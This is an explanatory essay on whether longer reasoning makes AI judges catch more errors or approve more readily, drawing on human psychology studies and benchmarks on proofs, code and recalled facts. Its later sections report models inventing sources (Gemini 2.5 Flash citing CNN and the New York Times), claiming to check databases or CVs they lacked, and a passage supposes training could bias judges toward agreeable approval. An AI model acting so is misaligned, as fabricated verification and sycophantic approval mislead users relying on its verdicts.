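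Relying on prior beliefs can also be rational. Suppose a person is 90% sure of a claim and hears a report about it. The source is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. The chance that the source is good rises from 50% to about 62% if the report supports the claim, and falls to about 26% if the report contradicts it. The person therefore has good reason to put more trust in a report that supports their belief, even if they don't care which side is right. Bago and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but acknowledge that their data cannot rule out rationalization.

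In an earlier experiment, the same three researchers compared people's quick first answers about news headlines with their answers after deliberation. In the title of their 2020 paper, they summarize the result as "deliberation reduces belief in false (but not true) news headlines". In the terms used for judges, F fell while H held steady, as we would expect if deliberation helps people find faults.

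The results for headlines and climate arguments are consistent if deliberation mainly helps people apply what they already know. Most readers know enough to see what is wrong with a blatantly false story once they think about it. Someone with false beliefs about the climate lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong with a misleading argument, and thinking longer makes it seem more convincing.

The climate and Swedish experiments compared hurried thinking with ordinary thinking. This is more like comparing an AI judge that answers at once with one that reasons a little than comparing moderate with very long reasoning. The experiments don't show whether people who had already thought for several minutes would judge better or worse after another hour.

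### What redirects the search

Asking people to search harder may not help if they search mainly for support for their view. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared a plain request to be fair with an instruction to consider the opposite, in which people asked themselves how they would have judged the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. Considering the opposite reduced the bias more. Kunda lists their experiment among those in which urging people to be accurate failed to remove a bias.

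Koehler's account suggests why instructions to be fair and to consider the opposite have different effects. A person trying to be fair can weigh the evidence carefully while still treating one hypothesis as true. Considering the opposite makes them temporarily treat the alternative as true, which gives it the advantage the favoured hypothesis had. A critique prompt, which asks an AI judge what is wrong with an answer, might work similarly. But people who explain only the alternative can become too confident in it, so a critique prompt could produce unjustified rejections as well as justified ones.

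People also search differently when they think an argument is someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* with a trick based on choice blindness. In choice blindness experiments, people who choose the more attractive of two photographs often fail to notice when an experimenter later hands them the other one as their choice (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2016). In the 2016 study, participants solved reasoning problems and wrote arguments for their answers. They then evaluated what they thought were other people's arguments about the same problems, but one was their own.

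Among the participants who did not notice that the argument was their own, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected it. They rejected it more often when their original answer had been wrong than when it had been right. This difference matters more for fault-finding than the overall rejection rate, because people who had merely become stricter would have rejected good and bad arguments about equally. The participants could have found at least some of their mistakes while writing, but had not looked for them.

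The experiments probably overstate how common this is. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* pointed out that about half of the participants noticed the trick. The researchers left them out of the analysis, and they tended to have done well on the logic problems. The remaining participants may have paid less attention than most people to the problems and to their own answers. Some may also have changed their minds only because they looked at the problem again.

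People can reasonably trust their own opinion over someone else's because they know the reasons behind it. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) discusses this as a possible cause of people's general preference for their own opinions. That knowledge cannot easily explain why participants rejected arguments they had written themselves, because the reasons were in front of them. Separate evidence is needed to show whether AI judges are also more lenient toward their own work.

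### Motive, prior belief and commitment

Suppose a teacher gives a weak essay a good mark. She may have a motive, such as wanting the pupil to pass. She may have a prior belief that the pupil usually writes well, and so assume that an unclear passage makes sense. Or she may be committed to an answer she has already given, having told a colleague after reading the first page that the essay was good.

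Experimenters often have trouble distinguishing motivated reasoning from reliance on prior beliefs. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s argued that people's existing expectations could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. Kahan and colleagues' experiment is open to a similar objection, since people who support gun control usually also believe that it reduces crime. Stagnaro and colleagues measured both political identity and prior belief. Participants were about 8 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their identity and 6 points more likely when it suited their prior belief. Each had a separate effect, though a survey question may measure prior belief too crudely to remove all of its influence from the estimated effect of identity.

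An AI judge could share these causes to different degrees.

| Cause | Could a judge share it? | Likely effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: wanting the answer to be right | Uncertain | More approvals, as far as the judge can justify them |
| Prior belief: expecting the answer to be right | Yes | Verdicts move towards what the judge believes about the subject |
| Commitment: having already called the answer right | Yes, within one chain of reasoning | The first stated verdict tends to persist |

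An AI judge has no party loyalty and no reputation to protect, so it lacks the usual human motives, but training could have much the same effect. If a model has learned that agreeable responses earn higher rewards, it may look for reasons to approve, whether or not it has a motive in Kunda's sense. A lean towards approval would not establish this on its own, because a judge could also approve too much if it overlooks errors or expects most answers to be correct.

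Prior beliefs are the easiest of the three to attribute to a judge. It has learned a lot about the subjects it judges, some of it false, and it may also have learned how often certain kinds of answers are right. Approving doubtful answers is then sensible as long as most answers really are correct.

An AI judge commits to a verdict more mechanically than a person does. The entrenchment that He and colleagues measured could arise because later steps build on earlier remarks, without anything like embarrassment at changing one's mind. It should also be easier to undo, because a judge that starts a new run, unlike a person, has no memory of its earlier verdict unless someone supplies it.

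Koehler's effect needs none of the three. The experimenter can choose the hypothesis, and the participant only has to explain it.

### Language models in the same experiments

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions that create motives in people affect language models in the same way. They repeated four political studies from 2013 to 2016 with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. The original studies had 8,558 participants, and the researchers planned to collect 3,574 responses from each model across the same experimental conditions.

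In the first study, participants gave their opinions on a US energy law. Some learned which parties supported it, and some expected to have to justify either their party affiliation or their opinion. The second study was about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and some participants read that politics had distorted the science. In the third, participants received strong or weak arguments about oil drilling and an immigration bill, and some learned that the parties were deeply divided. The fourth was about tax and education proposals, and varied the party endorsements and how much the issue seemed to matter to participants personally.

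Pate and colleagues then checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support did the same for the models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the models and the people put every pair of conditions in the same order, 0 if there is no relationship, and −1 if the order is always reversed. A value of 0.5 means agreement on about three-quarters of the pairs, ignoring ties. The highest value for any model in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and many values were close to zero. Models with built-in reasoning were no more consistent with people than the others.

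The models also differed from people in how they used the arguments. In the third and fourth studies, participants rated the arguments for and against a policy as well as the policy itself. People's support followed these ratings closely across conditions, with a tau of 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other. This relationship was weaker in every model. Most models also failed to rate the strong arguments consistently above the weak ones, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use them as judges.

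These results are only weak evidence that models lack motivated reasoning. The instructions were designed to appeal to party loyalty, and the models had no party. In the study on fracking and nanotubes, Pate and colleagues gave some models the demographic details of typical participants, including party affiliation, but those models' answers still did not follow the human pattern. However, the models in that study supported the technologies almost unanimously in every condition, which left little room for a motive to change their answers. Earlier work that Pate and colleagues cite did find something like motivated reasoning in models with an assigned personality.

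Refusals also make the comparison harder. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers in all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not give enough in any of them. Refusal rates often differed between conditions, so the remaining answers may not be typical.

Pate and colleagues also asked the five models without built-in reasoning to explain their reasoning before answering. The models answered more often, but their opinions came no closer to the human pattern. GPT-4o mini's tau on the energy law, for instance, fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The match between the models' support for a policy and their own ratings of the arguments did change. The table gives the tau between the two, with a dash where a model gave too few answers.

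| | Drilling and immigration: no reasoning | With reasoning | Tax and education: no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 8x7B | – | 0.72 | – | 0.27 |
| People | 0.79 | – | 0.90 | – |

The match improved in six of the seven cases where a comparison is possible. The models may have formed an opinion by thinking about the arguments, or they may have settled on an opinion first and rated the arguments to fit, which would be rationalization. Either would raise the tau, and Pate and colleagues did not analyse what the models wrote. The policy questions also had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot establish whether reasoning made the models better at telling good answers from bad ones. Testing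 that requires tasks with known answers, where an experimenter can raise a judge's reasoning effort and count how often it accepts bad answers and rejects good ones.

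## Raising reasoning effort on problems the judge can work out

Mathematics and code suit this test because solutions are objectively right or wrong and a capable judge can work out the result. On these tasks, judges that reason longer usually accept fewer wrong answers, which is consistent with the fault-finding hypothesis. Experiments on factual claims that a judge can only recall have found the opposite, so longer reasoning may help only when the judge can reach the answer by reasoning.

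### Marking difficult proofs step by step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had judges check solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions in separate steps, and the researchers kept 200 solutions. A team of 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked all 1,860 steps. Marking one solution took about 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed.

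The annotators failed a step if it contained a mistake, left out a case, used a theorem whose conditions did not hold, or relied on an earlier failed step, even if its own logic was sound. By this standard, 1,080 steps were correct and 780 were wrong.

The judges had to rule on every step. Pandit and colleagues compared them by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps a judge accepts, H, and the share of wrong steps it rejects, 1 − F:

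balanced F1 = 2H(1 − F) / (H + 1 − F)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two shares. A judge that accepts every step scores 0, although its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

The researchers ran three OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Between low and high effort, balanced F1 rose from 59.69 to 70.93 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 61.46 to 74.64 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5 had a higher score than both at low effort, and high effort raised it by 12.3%.

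These gains could have come from accepting more correct steps or from catching more wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues report the two rates separately only at the highest effort, where GPT-OSS-120B accepted 94.5% of correct steps and 38.3% of wrong ones. If the model had caught just as many wrong steps at low effort, its score of 61.46 would mean it accepted only about 61% of correct steps. None of the 23 language models in the study accepted fewer than 84%, so most, and perhaps all, of the gain came from catching more wrong steps.

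The table estimates F at low effort on the assumption that H was the same at both settings.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted (H) | Wrong steps accepted (F), low effort, estimated | Wrong steps accepted (F), high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.1% | 56% | 42.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.5% | 54% | 38.3% |

The estimates don't depend much on this assumption. For any low-effort H between 84% and 100%, the estimate for GPT-OSS-120B stays between 52% and 56%. With H fixed, the model's d′ rises from about 1.49 to 1.90 and its c moves from −0.86 to −0.65. It distinguishes right steps from wrong ones better and leans less towards approval, but it still accepts more than a third of the wrong steps.

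These figures probably exaggerate how many separate mistakes the extra reasoning uncovered. The 780 wrong steps came from only 158 solutions, and the judge was instructed to fail every step that depended on an earlier error. A judge that catches one mistake early in a proof can therefore correctly fail many later steps.

Whether a judge looks lenient also depends on whether it is scored on steps or whole solutions. At high effort, GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of correct steps and 21.3% of wrong ones, for a c of about −0.39. If a solution passes only when the judge accepts every step, 85.7% of fully correct solutions and 6.3% of flawed ones pass, for a c of about +0.23. GPT-5 therefore leans towards approving steps but towards rejecting whole solutions.

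### More votes instead of longer reasoning

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether many quick judgments could replace one long one. They ran GPT-OSS-20B at low effort 32 times on each solution, drew between 4 and 16 of those runs at random, and took the majority verdict on each step. Balanced F1 hardly changed as they added votes and stayed well below the score of a single high-effort run.

They argue that checking a proof is sequential, so spending more time on each step helps more than adding more rushed readings. Voting also cannot correct a mistake that the judge usually makes, whereas longer reasoning can change its usual verdict.

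Some ways of combining votes do help, but they work by changing the threshold. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models an olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, and compared their pass or fail decisions with those of human experts. The table shows agreement with the experts on about 200 proofs, for single runs and for two ways of combining three runs of the same model.

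| Judge | Single run (average) | Passes if most runs pass it | Passes if all three runs pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.0% | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.1% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.1% | 90.1% | 89.5% |

The unanimous rule is stricter than a single run, because one failing verdict is enough to fail a proof. It helped Gemma, which tends to give proofs too much credit, and GPT-OSS-120B, which sometimes passed a bad proof by chance. DeepSeek, which tends to give too little credit, did slightly better with an ordinary majority vote.

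*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve runs of one prompt with twelve runs spread over eight prompts. The varied prompts gave more accurate and more consistent verdicts, even though the researchers chose the best vote cut-off for the repeated prompt after seeing the results. On proofs where a model's verdict was uncertain, the vote from twelve runs of the same prompt often fell close to the cut-off, so the final verdict changed from one trial to the next.

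### Solving the problem again and comparing

Reasoning can expose faults on these tasks because the judge can solve the problem and compare its result with the candidate's. If the two differ, one must be wrong, even if the judge has not found the faulty step. Zhou and colleagues observed judges doing this without being told to, and this behavior explains much of the pattern in their results.

In the main experiment, 15 models judged one another's answers to 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in verbal and scientific reasoning. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. As problems became easier, judges accepted more of the correct answers but did not get consistently better or worse at rejecting wrong ones.

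The difference makes sense if judges solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A judge that gets a hard problem wrong may reject a correct answer because it doesn't match its own. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had another model look for mistakes in the reasoning behind GPT-4o's verdicts. On the hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of its false rejections.

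A simple model shows what longer reasoning should then do. Say that a judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Let s be the chance that the judge solves the problem correctly, and m the chance that its answer, when wrong, matches a wrong candidate answer. Then

H = s

F = (1 − s)m

If longer reasoning raises s from 0.5 to 0.8, H rises by the same amount. F falls from 0.25 to 0.10 when m is 0.5, and from 0.025 to 0.01 when m is 0.05. So a judge that uses the extra reasoning to solve the problem makes fewer errors of both kinds.

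The model also explains why the judges' balanced accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing on hard problems in the third group. Some of these problems had only three possible answers. A judge that always picks a wrong option rejects every correct answer. When there are only two wrong options, it also accepts about half of the wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy is 25%.

But judges cannot just be comparing their own answers with the solution's. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of a strong model's wrong maths solutions. If it had only compared answers, it would have had to make the same mistake as the strong model at least that often. More probably, seeing the worked solution often influenced its own reasoning. Longer reasoning would help with that only if the judge used it to work through the problem independently of the solution.

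The strength of the model that wrote an answer had only a slight effect on how often judges accepted correct answers, but a much larger effect on how often they caught errors. Zhou and colleagues analysed 98,782 wrong answers and found that weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or gave no final answer, all faults a judge can notice on a quick reading. Stronger models' mistakes tend to take more work to find, so reasoning effort can help most with those.

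Most of the 15 judges were instruction-tuned models that wrote a short explanation before each verdict. Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on, which made them reason at length first. As problems became easier, both kinds of judge accepted more correct answers, but only the thinking judges also rejected more wrong ones. An instruction-tuned judge may approve an answer to an easy problem without solving the problem itself, even when it could, whereas a thinking judge is more likely to work it out. Even with thinking on, the judges missed more errors when a strong model had written the answer.

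A model that can solve a problem also won't necessarily judge answers to it well. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 percentage points. On difficult problems, better solvers were hardly better judges, as even the best solver got only about 60% right.

### Newer tests on proofs and code

More recent experiments suggest that extra effort helps some judges much more than others. Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on olympiad proofs that human experts had marked. The judges had no reference solution. At higher effort, every model gave the same verdict across three runs more often, and the open models' balanced accuracy improved. But Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort had the best average balanced accuracy of all the standard judges, 87.7%, so high effort did not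 improve on it.

The smaller models had more room to improve because they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did. The two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. A prompt that demanded rigid step-by-step checking made models too strict, leading them to reject correct proofs, and it lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points even at high effort.

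Grayzel found a similar contrast. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human experts on 72% of proofs at minimal effort and 84% at its highest setting. On another 200 proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 84% of the time at both its default setting and high effort, although high effort increased its reasoning from about 2,400 tokens per proof to about 10,400.

Gemini's unchanged agreement hides a small shift. The other statistics Grayzel reports are enough to work out how many correct and flawed proofs it passed:

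| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs passed (H) | 54 of 57 (94.7%) | 51 of 57 (89.5%) |
| Flawed proofs passed (F) | 29 of 143 (20.3%) | 26 of 143 (18.2%) |
| c | −0.39 | −0.17 |

Ten verdicts changed between the two settings, and eight of them went from pass to fail. If Gemini had used the extra reasoning to justify approval, most of the changes should have gone from fail to pass. Ten changes are too few to establish that Gemini became stricter, particularly as Grayzel ran each setting only once, but they give no sign that it became more lenient.

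*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as code reviewers on the same 90 patches (proposed changes to a program) at low, medium and high effort. All three accepted fewer plausible but wrong patches at high effort than at low. Opus did about as well at medium effort as at high, within a margin of 15 percentage points, but the two smaller models did not. On its own, a drop in false acceptances could also come from the models being stricter with all patches. The effort setting also affects tool calls as well as reasoning, so it is not a pure measure of how long a judge deliberates.

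Effort matters less when someone has already done the difficult part of the judging by writing a detailed marking scheme. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gave judges such a scheme and varied their effort across 3,456 verdicts. Judges gave the same answers the same average score at every effort level. They were still sensitive to quality, since raising the effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that wrote the answers, increased its average score from 0.790 to 0.934 out of 1.

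More effort did make the judges more consistent. When GPT-5.6 Luna marked the same answer repeatedly, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. But average scores stayed flat, which is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning generally makes judges more generous, at least when they have a marking scheme to follow.

A prompt can also ask for more checking than the judge's reasoning budget allows. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), judges looked for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. With one prompt, a judge scored 0.546 on 151 pairs without reasoning and 0.669 at high effort. The researchers' best handwritten prompt scored 0.635 without reasoning, and high effort added only 0.013, which could be chance. Good instructions apparently provided most of the benefit that reasoning gave the first prompt.

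### Thinking switched on and off

Many models have a thinking mode that can be turned on or off, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning while keeping everything else the same. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two responses to an instruction. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so that a habit of favouring the first response could not raise the score. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two larger models.

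| Category | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | Thinking on | Qwen3-4B, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |

Thinking helped most on maths and code and on difficult chat questions, where the differences between responses are subtle. It did little for safety, where a written rubric raised Qwen3-4B to 95.3% without thinking. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgments depend on applying a specific policy, which a rubric spells out but free reasoning does not. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 51.5% to 70.3% on maths and code with thinking, but stayed below 50% on safety and difficult chat with or without it.

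Thinking required 1.3 to 4.3 times as much computation as answering without it. For Qwen3-4B on maths and code, it took about 2.5 times as much and raised accuracy by 19 points. Combining several answers without thinking took three times as much and raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. As with the proofs, longer reasoning was a better use of computation than combining more answers.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. The largest gains relative to the computation used were again in maths and code. On safety and knowledge questions, thinking helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the cases they examined, thinking was redundant when the better response was obvious, and harmful when the judge considered more factors and gave weight to irrelevant ones.

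Their estimates of the extra computation are higher than those of Jayarao and colleagues. On three sets of training and test data, Qwen3-4B used 3.4, 4.7 and 11.2 times as many tokens with thinking on. Jayarao and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead of tokens, which may explain part of the difference, since a judge has to process the same two responses in either mode.

To reduce computation, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to decide which comparisons needed thinking. On data similar to its training examples, the combined system matched and often exceeded the accuracy of a judge that always thought, with about half the computation. Apart from chance variation between runs, skipping thinking could raise accuracy only if thinking sometimes turned a right choice into a wrong one. Longer reasoning therefore seems to make some judgments worse even where it helps on average.

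### What paired comparisons cannot show

These paired results support the claim that reasoning helps a judge tell better responses from worse ones on maths and code, but they cannot show whether it makes the judge approve more responses. One response in each pair has to win, so the judge never decides whether either is good enough. If longer reasoning made a judge add two marks to every response, the same responses would win, but more wrong answers would reach a fixed pass mark.

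Signal detection theory makes the gap precise. If a judge picks whichever response has more evidence in its favour, its share of correct choices, P, determines d′:

d′ = √2 × z(P)

Qwen3-4B's improvement on maths and code, from 77.1% to 96.1%, corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 1.05 to 2.49. If the model judged single answers with these d′ values and a threshold, c, of zero in both modes, thinking would cut its false acceptance rate from 30% to 11%. If thinking also moved c by 0.72 towards approval, the rate would stay at 30%, and any larger shift would make the judge accept more wrong answers than it did without thinking. Paired accuracy with thinking would be 96.1% in every case, because the formula does not include c.

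## Raising reasoning effort on facts the judge can only recall

A judge asked to check the winning numbers of an old lottery draw has to remember them, because it can't calculate them. If it doesn't remember, any answer it produces for comparison is a guess. Extra effort usually reduced false acceptances in maths and code, where judges could solve the problem themselves. On facts judges could only recall, one family of models approved more false claims at higher effort and another did not.

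### Altered prices, scores and lottery numbers

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) studies why language models often recognise facts that they cannot state. One experiment used three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them. Closing prices of the S&P 500, an index of US shares, get the most coverage, NBA basketball scores get less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers get very little. The sample included 100 trading days, 50 games and 40 draws per year.

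For each fact, a model had to state it from memory, accept the true version and reject an altered one. The altered versions changed prices by up to 2% in either direction, scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20. As far as the researchers know, the models did not search the web. They gave a verdict on every claim.

The table shows results at low and then medium reasoning effort. Davidson and colleagues report the shares of true claims accepted and false claims rejected, averaged over the three kinds of facts. They do not report d′ or c; the table's values for these are approximate conversions of those averages.

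| Judge | True claims accepted (H) | False claims accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 1.27 → 1.56 | −0.28 → −0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.46 → 0.57 | 0.65 → 1.16 | −0.23 → −0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.71 → 0.83 | −0.58 → −0.46 | −0.26 → −0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.17 → 0.16 | 1.87 → 2.07 | 0.02 → −0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 1.90 → 2.02 | −0.28 → −0.27 |
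| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.78 → 0.63 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.92 → 0.66 | −0.31 → 0.00 |

All three GPT-5.4 models moved towards approval. The change was large in GPT-5.4 mini, which rejected 54% of the false claims at low effort and 43% at medium effort, below the 50% expected from random guessing. But its acceptance rate for true claims rose by 20 percentage points, so its d′, a measure of how well it separated true claims from false ones, also rose.

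Raising reasoning effort improves GPT-5.4 mini's overall accuracy when fewer than about 65% of the claims are false. When 90% are false, it lowers accuracy from about 56% to 48%.

The two larger Gemini models hardly changed, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite became stricter. Its acceptance rate fell by 15 points for true claims and 7 points for false ones, so it no longer leaned towards approval, but its d′ also fell. Raising the effort setting therefore moved c in opposite directions in different models. Longer reasoning about remembered facts does not in itself make a judge lenient. Some difference between the two companies' models, perhaps in training, must affect the result.

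Extra effort did not help the models state the facts themselves. GPT-5.4 gave the right figure 45% of the time at both settings, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 30% to 31%. The additional approvals of true claims are therefore unlikely to have come from recalling the right figure and comparing it with the claim. The models may still have recognised more of the true claims, because recognition can be much better than recall. At low effort, GPT-5.4 could state the score of a 2013 basketball game only half the time, but it accepted 80% of the correct scores from that period and rejected 88% of the altered ones.

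### How averages and wording affect the figures

Averaging easy and hard facts can distort d′. Suppose a judge accepts 93% of true claims about prices and 7% of false ones, but guesses about lottery numbers and accepts half of the claims, whether true or false. Averaged across the two topics, it accepts 71.5% of true claims and 28.5% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. If it still guesses about the lottery but accepts 93% of those claims, the averages become 93% and 50%, and d′ rises to about 1.5, although the judge is no better at telling true claims from false ones on either topic.

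The plain difference H − F avoids this problem and stays at 0.43 in the example. For GPT-5.4 mini it rose from 0.25 to 0.34, so part of the improvement in discrimination appears to be real, though modest. Davidson and colleagues conclude that effort made no meaningful difference to balanced accuracy, which went from 0.63 to 0.67.

The wording of the questions may also have affected the results. In their experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues asked both whether each answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to offset any tendency to agree. The models' written reasoning suggests that the experiment with real facts also used both wordings.

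The result for GPT-5.4 nano is a reason to suspect the wording of the questions. Its d′ is negative, so it accepted false claims more often than true ones, whereas a model that simply didn't know the facts would accept both equally often. A negative d′ could arise if the model was asked whether each true claim was correct and whether each altered claim was incorrect. The right reply would then always be "True", and a model that tended to reply "False" would do worse than chance.

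With that pairing, a growing habit of replying "True" would look like better discrimination, so wording could explain part of the rise in d′ for the GPT-5.4 models. Wording explains their shift towards approval less well. The extra approvals would have been "True" when the models were asked whether a claim was correct and "False" when they were asked whether it was incorrect, and a habit of giving one reply cannot produce both.

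### Approving a claim because it cannot be checked

Davidson and colleagues quote two pieces of reasoning by Gemini 3.1 Pro about old lottery draws. In the first, the model had to judge whether a statement about the draw of 6 August 2002 was incorrect. It noted that it had no database of past results, then reasoned that prompts like this one often contain statements copied correctly from real data. It assumed that this statement also matched the record and concluded that it was not incorrect.

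In the second, the model also could not check the numbers, but it came to the opposite verdict. It thought a set of numbers from more than two decades ago was likely made up to test for false information, so it rejected the claim. Both verdicts depended on a guess about who writes such questions and why, rather than on anything the model remembered about the draw.

The first of these is approval based on a prior belief that statements put to the model are usually true. Such reasoning can sound careful even when the verdict rests on the judge's general expectations. The two examples do not show that it becomes more common with longer reasoning, and they come from a model whose average lean was close to zero. Davidson and colleagues also observed that Gemini models often wrote that they were checking a database before giving a verdict, although they apparently had no database to check.

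False approvals were most common on the facts the models were least able to recall. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same altered claim in 3.0% of cases for share prices, 17.2% for basketball scores and 40.2% for lottery numbers. In each category they shared these errors more often than chance would predict, so a second judge from another company would catch fewer of them than if the two models' errors were independent.

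### How far the GPT-5.4 result reaches

The experiment compared only low and medium effort, so it cannot show whether the GPT-5.4 models would have kept moving towards approval at high effort, or how they would have judged without reasoning. It also covered only two families of models, and other developers' models might behave like either family or neither.

The facts were all numbers or sets of numbers, which may make false claims unusually hard to reject. An altered closing price looks as plausible as the real one and contradicts nothing else the judge is likely to know. A false claim about a person's career may contradict several facts the judge has learned, and longer reasoning could help the judge recall one of them. People who deliberated similarly became less likely to believe false headlines.

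Averages also don't show how verdicts on individual claims changed. Longer reasoning may have led GPT-5.4 mini to approve claims it at first leaned towards rejecting, or it may only have turned a slight lean towards approval into a consistent verdict.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on questions that presupposed a claim to varying degrees. Models with reasoning were 2 to 11% more accurate on average, but they still failed to challenge 37 to 70% of the false claims that questions strongly presupposed. They also took sides more often, which lowered their accuracy on claims that were partly true. When they endorsed a claim, their reasoning recalled evidence in its favour and built on it. Reasoning that gathers support in this way can still coincide with better average accuracy, as it did for the two larger GPT-5.4 models.

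### More attempts and more wrong answers

Testing models on factual questions shows more directly what longer reasoning does when memory fails. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models factual questions without any search tool. These included questions about single obscure facts, from SimpleQA, and questions that require combining several facts, from FRAMES. Most of the models were instructed to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were not given this instruction because with it they declined more than 80% of the questions.

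For most models, reasoning longer did not consistently produce more correct answers, and for several it produced more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The increase was 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B.

These errors mostly came from answering more often. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of GPT-OSS-20B's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini, by contrast, gave fewer wrong answers at high effort, but 93.1% of the wrong answers that disappeared on SimpleQA were replaced by declining to answer, not by correct answers. As in the experiment with altered facts, reasoning changed how readily models committed to an answer more than it changed their knowledge, and the direction depended on the model.

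These models were answering questions, and judging differs in two ways. A judge usually has to approve or reject, so it cannot decline when it is unsure. It also starts with a specific claim, the candidate answer, whereas a model answering a question must first come up with a guess. If reasoning tends to collect support for whatever claim is under consideration, a judge might start doing so sooner, but the answering experiments alone cannot show that it does.

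### Guesses that hardened

Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning at two effort levels when asked what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted its uncertainty and answered that it didn't know.

At high effort, the model began just as tentatively, suggesting 2008, 2004 and "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005, and a little later that the association's list for 2005 did include him, though it had access to neither document. After several rounds of doubt and renewed "checking", it wrote that it was fairly sure and answered 2005. The right answer was 1993, which the model had ruled out early on by asserting that the association first named fellows in 2001.

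Gemini 2.5 Flash went further and invented sources when asked for the amount of a defendant's bond at a Florida jail in 2006. With a limit of 256 tokens, the summary of its reasoning broke off before it reached a figure, and the model declined to answer. With 512, it attributed a figure of $2 million to CNN, the New York Times and summaries of court documents. The bond was $3,000, and the model had not looked anything up. Invented sources are worse than a guess for anyone who reads a judge's reasoning to decide whether to trust its verdict.

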